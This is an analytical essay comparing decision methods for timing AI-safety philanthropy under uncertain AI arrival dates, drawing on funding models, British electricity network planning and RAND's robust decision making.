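Correcting one multiplication nearly doubles the share for 2045. The fourth row raises Taylor's guesses for 2027 on power, values and reflection by four, eight and five percentage points, to match those for 2035. That is enough to change which date is chosen when all resources go to one date. Taylor and MacAskill said they might make this kind of revision on another day.

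The multipliers in the last row come from *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog. Compared with work in a world where the important decisions come between 2029 and 2036, the post treats work as three times as effective if they come earlier and a third as effective if they come later. Its reasons, taken from Greenblatt, concern how much a person can reduce the risk, so the row multiplies the post's figures by Taylor's values for the future. The post adapts its multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be "totally wrong".

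The choice can also change if some mismatched strategies work better than others. Greenblatt thinks work for an early date transfers well to a later one. Suppose a strategy for 2027 achieved half as much at the later dates as a strategy meant for them, while other mismatched strategies still achieved a third. For an undivided budget, the minimax regret choice would then change to 2027 on Taylor's figures (a maximum regret of 0.135 against 0.14) but remain 2035 on MacAskill's.

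A funder who cannot decide between the two authors might include both sets of figures as possible states of the world. Taylor's values are higher at every date, so the regrets calculated from them are always larger. The split is therefore 39%, 53% and 8% again, and MacAskill's more pessimistic view of the future does not affect it.

Expected value uses the same contested payoffs, but probabilities can keep the disagreement from affecting the decision. Someone who thinks 2027 three times as likely as 2035, and 2045 unlikely, should choose 2027 on either author's published figures. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so any change in the relative payoffs can change how the budget is divided. These payoffs are themselves based on probabilities about coups, Chinese power and the moral values of future leaders. A funder who chooses minimax regret because they distrust forecasts of AI's arrival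 therefore still relies on forecasts of the following century, which are even harder to check.

### Different advice for workers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill think work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Which part of that range to aim for depends on what a person has to offer.

Researchers and policy specialists who know the field well and can start immediately should focus on early arrival dates. They should prioritise a 2027 arrival over a 2035 one if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points for 2027 or 1 point for 2035 should therefore choose 2027 on Taylor's figures but 2035 on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that these researchers and specialists meet the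 condition, because skilled labour would be scarcer than money if AI came that soon. The end of 2027 is much closer now than when they wrote, and Jurkovic urges people without technical training to press AI companies directly for a pause or slowdown, or to lobby California's government for one.

*Timelines to what?* applies similar reasoning to a master's degree that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective until 2036. Greenblatt puts 15% of the important decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. With those weights, the degree is worth 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63, slightly more than the 0.60 from starting work at once. With the leverage multipliers, the degree is worth about 0.61 and starting at once about 0.87.

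Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover plan for transformative AI arriving around 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely if it arrives later, since safety research will have had longer to grow and slower progress would give institutions more warning. Other improvements would then be more likely to matter. They are unsure whether those improvements would also be easier to make, because people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese developers took over AI development.

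Funders working against AI takeover should aim closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well before 2027 because new organisations have little time to hire and train people. A later date gives grants time to build capacity and funds time to grow. At effective altruism's historical growth rate of 10–25% a year, resources would be about two to six times larger after eight years. Slower progress might also leave a period when donors could pay for AI systems that do research, which a company can copy as soon as one can do the job. But governments and other donors may by then be spending so much on the problem that an extra grant achieves less.

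This advice can hold even if 2027 is fairly likely. If a funder's money would reduce the risk only half as much by 2027 as by 2035, preparing for 2027 has the higher expected value only when that date is more than about 2.6 times as likely as 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 times on MacAskill's. MacAskill has since gone further and suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away only about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30–50%, partly on the expectation that the supply of donations will grow faster than investments in AI.

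## A spending model solved for different AI arrival dates

MacAskill and Manifund disagree about how fast a donor should spend, partly because they disagree about the arrival date. Money spent now can help if transformative AI comes soon, while money saved earns a return and can pay for more work if it comes late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that calculates the best spending schedule for a given forecast. The model covers only work to make AGI go well, and several of its inputs, from October 2022, are badly out of date. But it uses a full probability curve for the arrival date instead of just two dates, and its results measure how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong date.

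### From money to a chance of success

In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides how much to spend each year. The simplest version has three equations:

money: M′(t) = r × M(t) − x(t)

research: R′(t) = x(t)^η

overall chance of success: U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) dt, where Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R(t) − R₀)))

M is the funder's capital, and M′ is its rate of change. Capital grows at the rate r and falls by x, the amount spent. Spending adds to a stock of research, R. The exponent η is below 1, so returns to spending diminish. Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.3, which means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research.

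Q(t) is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time t. It rises with research along an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps little at first, then a lot, then little again once success is nearly certain. R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The integral averages Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by p(t), the forecast probability density of arrival at time t. With only two possible dates, it would reduce to the expected value p × Q(early) + (1 − p) × Q(late), where p is the probability of the early date.

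Growth favors waiting, but diminishing returns limit how long a funder should wait. With η at 0.3, spending $10 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year, so a funder cannot save everything and buy the same results at the last moment.

The full version adds a second stock, influence over the companies that develop AI. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, but influence loses half in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", which replaces R in the formula for success. A discount of 2% a year allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. A computer then searches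 for the schedule with the highest U, but does not always find it.

### The best rate for each date

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. In the model, if AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The chance of success also rises more slowly with preparedness in the harder cases. Under these assumptions, preparedness would have to rise by about 5.5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case to reach a 50% chance of success.

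The table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is the percentage by which the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success, compared with spending 4% a year forever.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
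| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer also give 6.5% for the hard case with a 2050 median, so the figures are approximate. They put actual spending in 2022 at 3% or less, below every rate in the table.

An earlier date raises the best spending rate at every level of difficulty. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and more saving if it is far away, because a funder with decades to wait can let the money grow until it is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. The hard case has the widest range of best rates, from 5% to 35%, but getting the rate right is worth least there. Even with a 2030 median, the best schedule improves on spending 4% a year by only about an eighth, because no amount of spending makes success likely so soon.

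Manifund's 30–50% before the end of 2029 is very roughly 11–21% a year, within the table's range. MacAskill's 5% is less than 2% a year, but he wants to save money for the intelligence explosion itself, and the table assumes that nobody gets a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer also tried a version with such a warning, which they call a fire alarm. If the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the discounted chance of success rose by 36%. To their surprise, the best spending rate before the warning rose too. This result is doubtful because one reader noticed that the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook accepted the criticism and pointed out that the main results don't include the alarm.

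In the model, it is sometimes best to save despite an early forecast or to spend fast despite a late one. With a 2030 median, saving can still be best if success is almost hopeless now but achievable after decades of work, provided that research can largely replace influence. With a 2050 median, fast spending can be best if influence is essential and will soon be much more expensive. Cook and Corlouer think the second case deserves more study because a funder can act on it only now.

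### Money and forecasts since 2022

Cook and Corlouer put the effective altruism movement's total wealth at $32.3 billion. Of this, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. They assumed that at least $4 billion of the total was for AI safety, and that this sum was growing by 20% a year, with the growth rate falling towards 8.5%.

Much larger sums have since appeared. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made its founders' pledge worth $112 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Olson values the OpenAI foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that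 Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. Only part of this will go to AI safety, but spending there is already rising quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

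In the model, a richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital because it can reach the steep part of the curve immediately, while a poorer one should save first. Starting with ten times as much money roughly doubles the discounted chance of success, from 0.32 to 0.67. The new wealth is therefore a reason to raise the rates in the table, if enough of it is available for AI safety.

Saved money may not grow as smoothly as the model assumes. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. One respondent put the chance at 10% or higher. Many safety funders hold much of their wealth in AI, and a crash would probably come with slower progress. AI shares saved for a late arrival date could therefore lose value in exactly the futures where the funder needs them. The model leaves out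 this risk because it treats growth and the arrival date as independent. Selling the shares and investing in something else would reduce the risk without requiring the funder to spend any faster.

Forecasts have moved just as far. The Metaculus median was 2040 when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and August 2032 by the spring of 2026. In an interview with Patel (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government arriving within a year, if nobody slows development. The three columns of the table are best read as medians 8, 18 and 28 years away. The Metaculus date is nearer than the first column, and Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first and the second. Cook and Corlouer's curves also gave AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few years. A funder who takes the newest forecasts seriously would need a curve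 with much more weight on those years, which would raise the best initial spending rate.

### The cost of planning for the wrong date

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), published two months after the first article, calculates what happens when a funder follows the wrong forecast. One forecast has a median of 2027, and the other, based on Metaculus, has a median of 2039. Each cell below gives the discounted chance of success in the medium case.

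| Schedule built for | If the 2027 forecast is right | If the 2039 forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2027 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Median 2039 | 0.178 | 0.172 |

Switching to the schedule built for the correct forecast raises the chance of success by 20% if that forecast is 2027 and by 35% if it is 2039. Cook also used a second model, in which a community either builds up its people, skills and trust or uses them up on urgent work. The gains there were about 18% and 45%. The post's opening summary reverses these results, giving the larger gain to somebody who wrongly expected a late date. That appears to be a slip, because the calculated values in both models and Cook's own discussion give the larger gain to somebody who wrongly expected an early date.

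These losses are regrets in all but name. The 2027 schedule has a regret of 0.045 if the later forecast is right, and the 2039 schedule has a regret of 0.035 if the earlier one is right. A funder who had to choose one of the two would pick the 2039 schedule under minimax regret. Under expected value, the 2027 schedule is better only if the chance that its forecast is right is above

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.035) = 0.56

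The threshold is about 0.77 in the second model. A funder can also blend the schedules, and with diminishing returns a blend may well do better than either schedule alone.

In these regret calculations, unlike those in the two-date example, each possible state of the world is a forecast that covers many dates. The 2039 forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 25% chance of AGI after 2060, so the schedule built for it already hedges. Both schedules would fall further short of what a funder who knew the exact date could achieve. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the funder never changes course. A funder who had planned for 2027 and saw no AGI by 2032 would slow down, although the money already spent would be gone.

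### What a better forecast is worth

Large errors do a lot of harm in Cook's results, but small ones hardly matter. Changing the probability assigned to the 2027 forecast by less than 10 percentage points brings little or no gain, and even moving it from 40% to 60% brings very little.

Small errors do so little harm because the value of a schedule changes smoothly and levels off around the best one. Near that point, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. In the main model, a shift from certainty in one forecast to certainty in the other produces a loss of about 0.04. If the loss grew exactly with the square, a shift of 10 percentage points would produce a hundredth of that, or 0.0004.

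The same figures give an upper bound on the value of research into arrival dates. If a funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely could learn which was right, the average chance of success would be half of 0.213 plus half of 0.172, or about 0.193. Without that knowledge, the funder can already get 0.175 by following the 2039 schedule. Perfect knowledge therefore improves the result by at most about 10%, and by less if a blended schedule beats 0.175. A real forecasting project would provide much weaker evidence.

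Cook concludes that people who are very confident of an early date have the most to gain from checking it, especially if they are giving up long-term growth because of it. In 2022 the funders as a group had less to gain because they were spending too little under both forecasts, even the 2039 one. It is unclear whether this is still true, since both the money available and the spending have grown so much.

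### A schedule for many sets of inputs

The arrival date is only one of about 40 inputs. Cook guessed the others after thinking about each for about five minutes. A later addition to Cook and Corlouer's article therefore gives nearly every input a range. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of inputs from those ranges, and calculates how each spending schedule would do with each set. Among schedules that spend the same share of capital every year, spending 4–6% had the best average result. Among those that change the share once, the best was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and calls the results preliminary.

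The earlier table's baseline, a constant 4%, is within the 4–6% range, so most of the gains in that table are available only to a funder who knows the inputs well enough to tailor the schedule to them. The two sets of rates are not fully comparable, because a fixed rate has to suit every later decade as well as this one. The simulation also includes the fire alarm. Cook expects the best rate would be higher without it, although adding an alarm raised the rate in the original model.

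Cook describes the chosen schedules as robust because they work across a wide variety of worlds. But the simulation selects the schedule with the highest average over the uncertain inputs, so it still maximises expected value. Minimax regret would instead score each schedule by its largest shortfall from the best schedule for any one set of inputs.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending 5% a year beats spending 35% by one percentage point in nine draws out of ten and loses by six points in the tenth. The slower schedule does better by 0.3 points on average, but its largest regret is six points and the faster schedule's is one, so 35% is the minimax regret choice. Drawing more samples makes the average more reliable, but it can raise the largest regret and never lower it.

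### Work by others, and uses for the money that is left

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it counts only the research the funder pays for. They say this matters most if AGI arrives late, because universities, companies and governments will have had longer to contribute. Leaving out their work is harmless if they do little, but if they do a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly affects the outcome. Outside work is already substantial, since Olson reports that Anthropic will continue to do much of its safety research in-house. AI systems that can do safety research would add more. The main model leaves them out, and it also gives the funder no way to delay AGI.

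The assumption of a single funder also matters. A reader of the model pointed out that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will respond, which turns the optimisation problem into a game that is much harder to solve.

An earlier and simpler model by Michael Dickens gives much lower rates. It has six inputs, and the funder decides only once a decade how much to spend. In the model, AGI is safe if the funder has paid for enough research by the time it arrives, but nobody knows how much is enough. If AGI is safe, any money left can still do good, with diminishing returns.

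| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| About 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | At most 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In both models, an earlier arrival date calls for faster spending. But when the median arrival date is about a decade away, Dickens's best rate is 5%, while Cook and Corlouer's is between 25% and 35%. Much of this gap probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money left when AGI arrives is worth nothing. Dickens assumed the same in an early draft of the model, and its best rates were much higher, sometimes high enough to spend the whole budget in one decade.

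Leaving other causes out has a similar effect. Cook and Corlouer take the share of money for AI risk as given, so a dollar spent on safety never means one less for bed nets. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* addresses the separate question of how large that share should be, for whole countries, and finds that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For a funder who expects AGI within about ten years, the best rate depends heavily on what money will buy afterwards. A funder who thinks money will be useless by then has reason to spend at something like Cook and Corlouer's rates, while one who expects it to keep its value should be closer to Dickens's rate of 5%.

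## Least worst regret in planning Britain's electricity network

British electricity planners have used minimax regret, which they call "least worst regret", to decide which power lines to build and how much generating capacity to pay for. National Grid ESO, the company that ran the transmission system until the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over, applied the rule every year in its Network Options Assessment. Anderson and Zachary mention similar proposals for flood defences, waste management and climate policy. They think public bodies like the rule partly because these decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms, and a fixed procedure with no subjective probabilities protects the planner from suspicions of favouritism.

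### A regret table for power lines

When wind farms produce more electricity than the nearby lines can carry, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. These payments are called constraint costs. A new line reduces them, but it is expensive and can take longer to build than the wind farms it serves. If the operator builds too early, customers pay for a line they barely use, and if it builds too late, they pay the constraint costs.

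Future congestion depends on climate policy, the economy and new technology. The operator therefore wrote four scenarios, which combined high or low prosperity with high or low environmental ambition, and gave them no probabilities. NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, from about 2017, explains why. A gas company would probably give a low-carbon future a lower probability than an offshore wind developer would, even if both answered honestly. Anyone who controlled the probabilities could change which lines the operator recommended. The operator also thought it inappropriate to assign probabilities to decisions that ministers had not yet made.

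A computer model of the electricity market estimates how much each investment would save in each scenario. National Grid ESO's *Network Options Assessment* (2018), a set of slides, shows the next step with hypothetical figures. The table gives net benefits in millions of pounds, with regrets in brackets.

| Strategy | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Scenario D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
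| 1 | 380 (20) | 120 (45) | 350 (0) | 160 (25) | 45 |
| 2 | 200 (200) | 165 (0) | 50 (300) | 150 (35) | 300 |
| 3 | 400 (0) | 125 (40) | 250 (100) | 185 (0) | 100 |

In scenario A, strategy 1 costs £40 million and saves £420 million in constraint costs, for a net benefit of £380 million. Strategy 3 would yield £400 million, the most of any strategy, so strategy 1's regret is £20 million. Strategy 1 is chosen because it has the lowest maximum regret across all the scenarios, but this depends on scenario C. Without scenario C, the maximum regrets for strategies 1, 2 and 3 would be £45 million, £200 million and £40 million, and strategy 3 would be chosen.

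### Deciding one year at a time

The operator worked out the best set of projects for each scenario separately, then looked for projects that were needed in at least one scenario as soon as they could be ready. It used the rule only to decide whether to spend the next year's money on those projects or wait, not to choose a whole network. A year later it repeated the exercise with updated scenarios.

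This keeps the regrets small. Going ahead with an unnecessary line wastes at most one year's spending, and the calculation assumes that waiting delays a necessary line by only a year. It also assumes that planners will know by the end of that year which scenario they are in, which NESO admits is an approximation.

Early design work is cheap, so one scenario with heavy congestion is enough to justify it. Construction can cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so one scenario in which nobody needs the line can be enough to stop the project. Planners who follow the procedure can therefore approve the first stages of a line and later delay or cancel it. They can also pay for early work on two lines when only one will be needed, which keeps both available until the choice is clearer.

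### Generating capacity for the winter of 2019–20

National Grid also used least worst regret to advise the government on how much generating capacity to secure for each winter. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reconstructs the 2015 recommendation, which concerned the winter of 2019–20. The cost of each capacity level in a scenario was

cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts

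Another megawatt was therefore worth buying as long as the expected shortage exceeded 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9, hours a year. The expected shortfall drops roughly exponentially as capacity rises.

National Grid considered 19 scenarios, made up of five major ones and 14 variations, such as a colder winter. A capacity of 47.8 gigawatts gave the smallest maximum regret. The published recommendation was 47.9 gigawatts because National Grid considered only capacity levels that just met the official reliability standard in one of its scenarios.

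Two of the 19 scenarios determined this figure, and neither was among the five major ones. In a low-demand version of Slow Progression, the regret came from buying too much capacity, while in a cold-winter version of Consumer Power it came from buying too little. The two regrets were equal at 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 scenarios would have made no difference unless one of them became more extreme than these two. As with the share x in the two-date example, the choice of a single quantity depends on at most two scenarios, so Zachary urges planners to examine the extreme ones with particular care.

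In this case the recommendation was sound anyway. Giving the five major scenarios equal probabilities would have led to 47.7 gigawatts, and giving all 19 equal probabilities would have led to 48.0. At the assumed price, the difference of 0.3 gigawatts costs about £15 million a year, while the total costs more than £2 billion. Zachary attributes the agreement to the regret curves having nearly the same shape and the scenarios being spaced fairly evenly between the extremes. According to Anderson and Zachary, the operator examined its scenarios more thoroughly in 2017 and the recommendation held up again. But in 2021 a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

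### Ofgem's objection and the operator's replies

In September 2016 Ofgem, the energy regulator, asked the operator to review its method for planning power lines. Ofgem was worried that Gone Green, a scenario with rapid decarbonisation, could lead the operator to build lines too early or build lines that few would use.

NESO accepts that this can happen and cites Zachary's paper. The regret from an unnecessary line cannot exceed what the line cost, but the regret from congestion has no such limit, so the scenario with the most congestion can dominate the result. The operator kept Gone Green because no other scenario met the national decarbonisation target for 2050. This is a reason to study the scenario, but a target is weak evidence that the country will meet it. The operator also considered giving the two extreme scenarios less weight. Reducing both weights by a similar amount would not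 change the answer, and if the operator reduced them much further, the next most extreme scenarios would determine it instead.

Zachary also criticises the rule because an option nobody chooses can change the decision, as the new project did in the two-date example. The operator replied that an option which is best in some scenario is relevant even if nobody chooses it, and that planners should consider only options that somebody could deliver.

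It also introduced two checks. One is to calculate how probable a scenario would have to be for expected value to support the same decision. In the table above, strategy 1 beats strategy 3 on average if scenario C has a probability above about 14% and the other three scenarios are equally likely. A planner who thinks C is less likely than that has reason to challenge the result. The operator's version is simpler and compares only the two scenarios that decide the outcome.

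The other check is a committee of the operator's experts, which votes on close cases while an Ofgem representative observes. Its members recommend whatever they believe is best for consumers "on the balance of probabilities". In the 2021/22 assessment they began using a technique from the University of Melbourne that, according to NESO, shows how recommendations change with the probability of each scenario. The operator therefore used probabilities to check the results of a main calculation that left them out.

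### Why NESO is changing its method

NESO later commissioned a review of the rule, which Zachary co-wrote. In *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) conclude that least worst regret often gives a good answer but not always the best one. They recommend robust Bayesian analysis, which means calculating expected costs for many combinations of scenario probabilities and looking for an option that is best, or nearly best, under all the plausible combinations.

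The reviewers tested both methods on five possible network investments and four scenarios. Least worst regret selected all five investments. When the reviewers raised the cost of that package by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04%, the rule dropped one investment. This was not a serious fault, because the two packages were almost equally good and choosing the wrong one would have cost little. Robust Bayesian analysis also changed its top choice, but it had the advantage of showing how close the packages were. The new top choice was best in 57% of the probability combinations and the full package in about 42%. These percentages depend on how the analysts sampled the probabilities, so they are not the chances that each package is the right choice.

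Under its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), NESO will plan for the government's chosen pathway for the energy system instead of the set of equal scenarios. It will compare network designs for that pathway by cost-benefit analysis, then vary the assumptions and test the preferred design against events such as extreme heat. It may also test the design on other pathways. NESO had already noted that least worst regret might not suit planning with a single pathway, or investment ahead of need.

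The new plan will come every three years instead of every year. Projects go ahead if delivery has to begin before the next plan, and most others wait for reassessment. Ofgem's *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology* is conditional. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reports that the first plan is due by the end of 2028.

A government can plan on one energy pathway partly because it can help bring that pathway about through subsidies and planning rules. New lines also attract the wind farms they were meant to serve. A foundation that funds long-horizon work does not make a late arrival of transformative AI more likely, unless the work slows AI down, so it has less reason than a government to plan for a single date.

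### Extreme scenarios and yearly reviews for an AI funder

An AI funder also has to choose scenarios by hand, and the most extreme dates can decide the budget. Anderson and Zachary suggest a partial remedy, which is to name some core scenarios and require each extreme one to be no more likely than the core scenario it belongs to. In the two-date example, adding an even later date at which long-horizon work is worth 12 cut the early-date share from 60% to 47%. Suppose the funder will say only that this date is no more likely than 2070. The worst case then gives the two late dates equal probability, so the regret from a late arrival is the average of 6x and 10x:

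9(1 − x) = 8x, so x = 9/17, or about 53%

The extreme date still affects the budget, but it no longer displaces 2070 completely. The funder needs to rank the two dates by likelihood but does not have to assign a probability to either.

The check with implied probabilities is also easy to apply to AI funding. A funder who puts the whole budget into early-date work rather than long-horizon work can ask whether an early date has a probability above 0.4. If that seems implausible, the regret calculation is a poor reason for the choice.

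The table is much harder to fill in for AI work. Engineers know roughly what a power line costs, how much it can carry and that it will last 40 to 50 years. The savings are in pounds, and NESO can also put a price on carbon emissions, though it leaves some effects on landscapes and communities out of the monetary calculation and ranks designs on them separately. The payoffs for AI work are much less certain. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for 2045, for example, differed by a factor of three.

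Network planners also make many similar decisions and can learn by comparing their scenarios with what happens. Their errors may not cancel out, however, because many projects depend on the same economy and government policies. Transformative AI arrives at most once, so a funder has no such series of results to learn from.

The yearly review needs the most care, because it can postpone long-horizon work repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding this year's money from early-date work loses 3 units if AI arrives early, because only a few years remain, and that postponing long-horizon work by a year loses only 0.2 units if AI arrives late. Minimising the worst regret one year at a time would give early-date work 3/3.2, or about 94%, of this year's money. If the date is still unknown a year later, the same calculation will postpone most of the long-horizon work again, and this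 could continue until the early 2030s have passed.

NESO describes an alternative for cases where the uncertainty will not be resolved soon. Planners choose the whole programme that does best across all the scenarios, carry out its first year and then recalculate. An AI funder who did this could still pay for the most urgent work first, but would set money aside for long-horizon work from the start.

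## Robust decision making, from carbon taxes to AI dates

Britain's network planners wrote their scenarios by hand, and the two most extreme ones could decide the result. In robust decision making (RDM), a computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures, and analysts find where a plan fails and use those failures to improve it. According to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

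### Carbon taxes in 1,611 futures

Economic theory suggests that a carbon tax is the most efficient way to cut emissions, and that subsidies for clean technology add unnecessary costs unless they correct a market failure. One possible failure is that early buyers of a new technology make it cheaper and show others how well it works, but receive no reward for this. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) examined when a government that doesn't know the size of these benefits should add a subsidy to the tax.

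They built a simulation in which many energy users choose among technologies with high emissions (such as coal), medium emissions (natural gas) or low emissions (renewables or new nuclear plants). The users differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a technology by asking others who have used it, and its price can fall as more people adopt it. Their choices determine emissions and energy costs, which both affect economic growth.

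The model had more than 40 parameters, many of them barely known. Robalino and Lempert assigned them no probabilities and instead searched for combinations of values that fitted the energy market and emissions of 1995 and did not let any technology spread from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. They found 1,611 plausible combinations, in which annual carbon emissions over the following century ranged from about one billion tons to more than 30 billion.

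The study compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but dropped back to $100 if economic growth fell too low. The subsidy ended when low-emission technology reached half the market, or after 15 years if its market share was still below a fifth.

Comparing the policies across every parameter at once would have been slow and hard to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used a statistical analysis to find which parameters best predicted whether low-emission technology would have more than 20% of the market in 2045. They chose four and added a fifth for climate damage:

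- how fast the technology's price falls as its use grows
- how quickly users learn from each other
- how much users' preferences differ
- how strongly users dislike risk
- how much damage climate change does

They varied these five and held the rest at their average values. In each future, a policy's regret was the difference between the present value of total GDP from 1995 to 2045 under the best policy and under that policy.

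The tax alone did best when the first four factors were all small. Otherwise, the combination usually did better. Differences between users matter even if the average user stays the same, because some users will be enthusiasts whom a subsidy can persuade to buy early. Moderate risk aversion favoured the tax alone, while low and high risk aversion favoured the combination. The subsidy alone was never a good response to climate change.

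Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this. They mapped which policy had the higher expected value for each pair of probabilities, one that the early-adoption benefits were negligible and the other that climate damage was low. To prefer the combination, a policymaker needed to give odds of only about one to two that the benefits were important. Two officials who disagreed about the probabilities could therefore check whether their disagreement affected the choice.

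Because the map rested on only five factors, Robalino and Lempert finished by searching the full range of parameters for counterexamples, examining about 5,000 combinations. The tax alone won in some further cases where users learned nothing from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, or where energy costs had no effect on growth. In other cases, the results varied too randomly to show which policy was better. A search like this cannot prove that there are no more exceptions. It also tests the policies only within one simulation, which Robalino and Lempert considered very crude, so it cannot reveal whether real buyers learn in the way the model assumes.

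### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Later RDM studies automate part of this work with scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the simulated futures for simple conditions that most of a plan's failures have in common. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) explains the method with David Groves and Robert Lempert's study of water supply in southern California. Groves and Lempert considered 24 strategies and 16 uncertain factors, such as population growth, and simulated 500 futures. They then tested the strategy that looked best under the state water department's demand projections, and counted it as failing in any future where another strategy cost less by more than a set amount.

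The algorithm looks for sets of futures, or "boxes", that can be described by a few factors. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the boxes, and density is the share of futures inside a box that are failures. In California, two boxes defined by three of the 16 factors covered 75% of the failures. In "Rapid Growth", the region ran short of water, and in "Soft Landing", it paid for more supply than it needed. The boxes' densities were 61% and 63%.

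So a quarter of the failures happened outside both boxes, and the strategy succeeded in more than a third of the futures inside them. Analysts accept this loss of accuracy because officials can plan for two named dangers much more easily than for a cloud of points in 16 dimensions.

### The two-date budget as an RDM problem

In the two-date example, a funder using RDM would first decide how much regret is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 4 at either date. If x is the share of the budget for early-date work, the regret is 9(1 − x) if AI is early and 6x if it is late. The plan passes at both dates when

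9(1 − x) ≤ 4, so x ≥ 5/9, or about 56%

6x ≤ 4, so x ≤ 2/3, or about 67%

Any share in this range is acceptable, including the minimax-regret share of 60%. The next step is to look for conditions that would make the 60% split fail. The split passes at both dates, so the date alone cannot make it fail, but errors in the payoffs can. The funder put the advantage of early-date work if AI is early (A) at 9, and the advantage of long-horizon work if AI is late (B) at 6. With 40% of the budget in long-horizon work, the regret from an early date is 0.4A, which exceeds 4 when A is above 10. The regret from a late date is 0.6B, which exceeds 4 when B is above about 6.7.

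An error of about 11% in either figure is therefore enough to push the plan's maximum regret over the limit. That is a very small margin for estimates of this kind, partly because the limit of 4 is just above 3.6, the smallest maximum regret any split can achieve. With a limit of 5, A could rise to 12.5 and B to about 8.3.

To imitate a simulation, suppose A ranges from 5 to 13 and B from 3 to 9, with futures spread evenly over both ranges. The table shows how often three budgets stay within the limit of 4.

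| Early-date share | Passes if AI is early | Passes if AI is late | Passes overall, half the futures early | Passes overall, a quarter early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 28% | 100% | 64% | 82% |
| 60% | 63% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| 69% | 100% | 46% | 73% | 60% |

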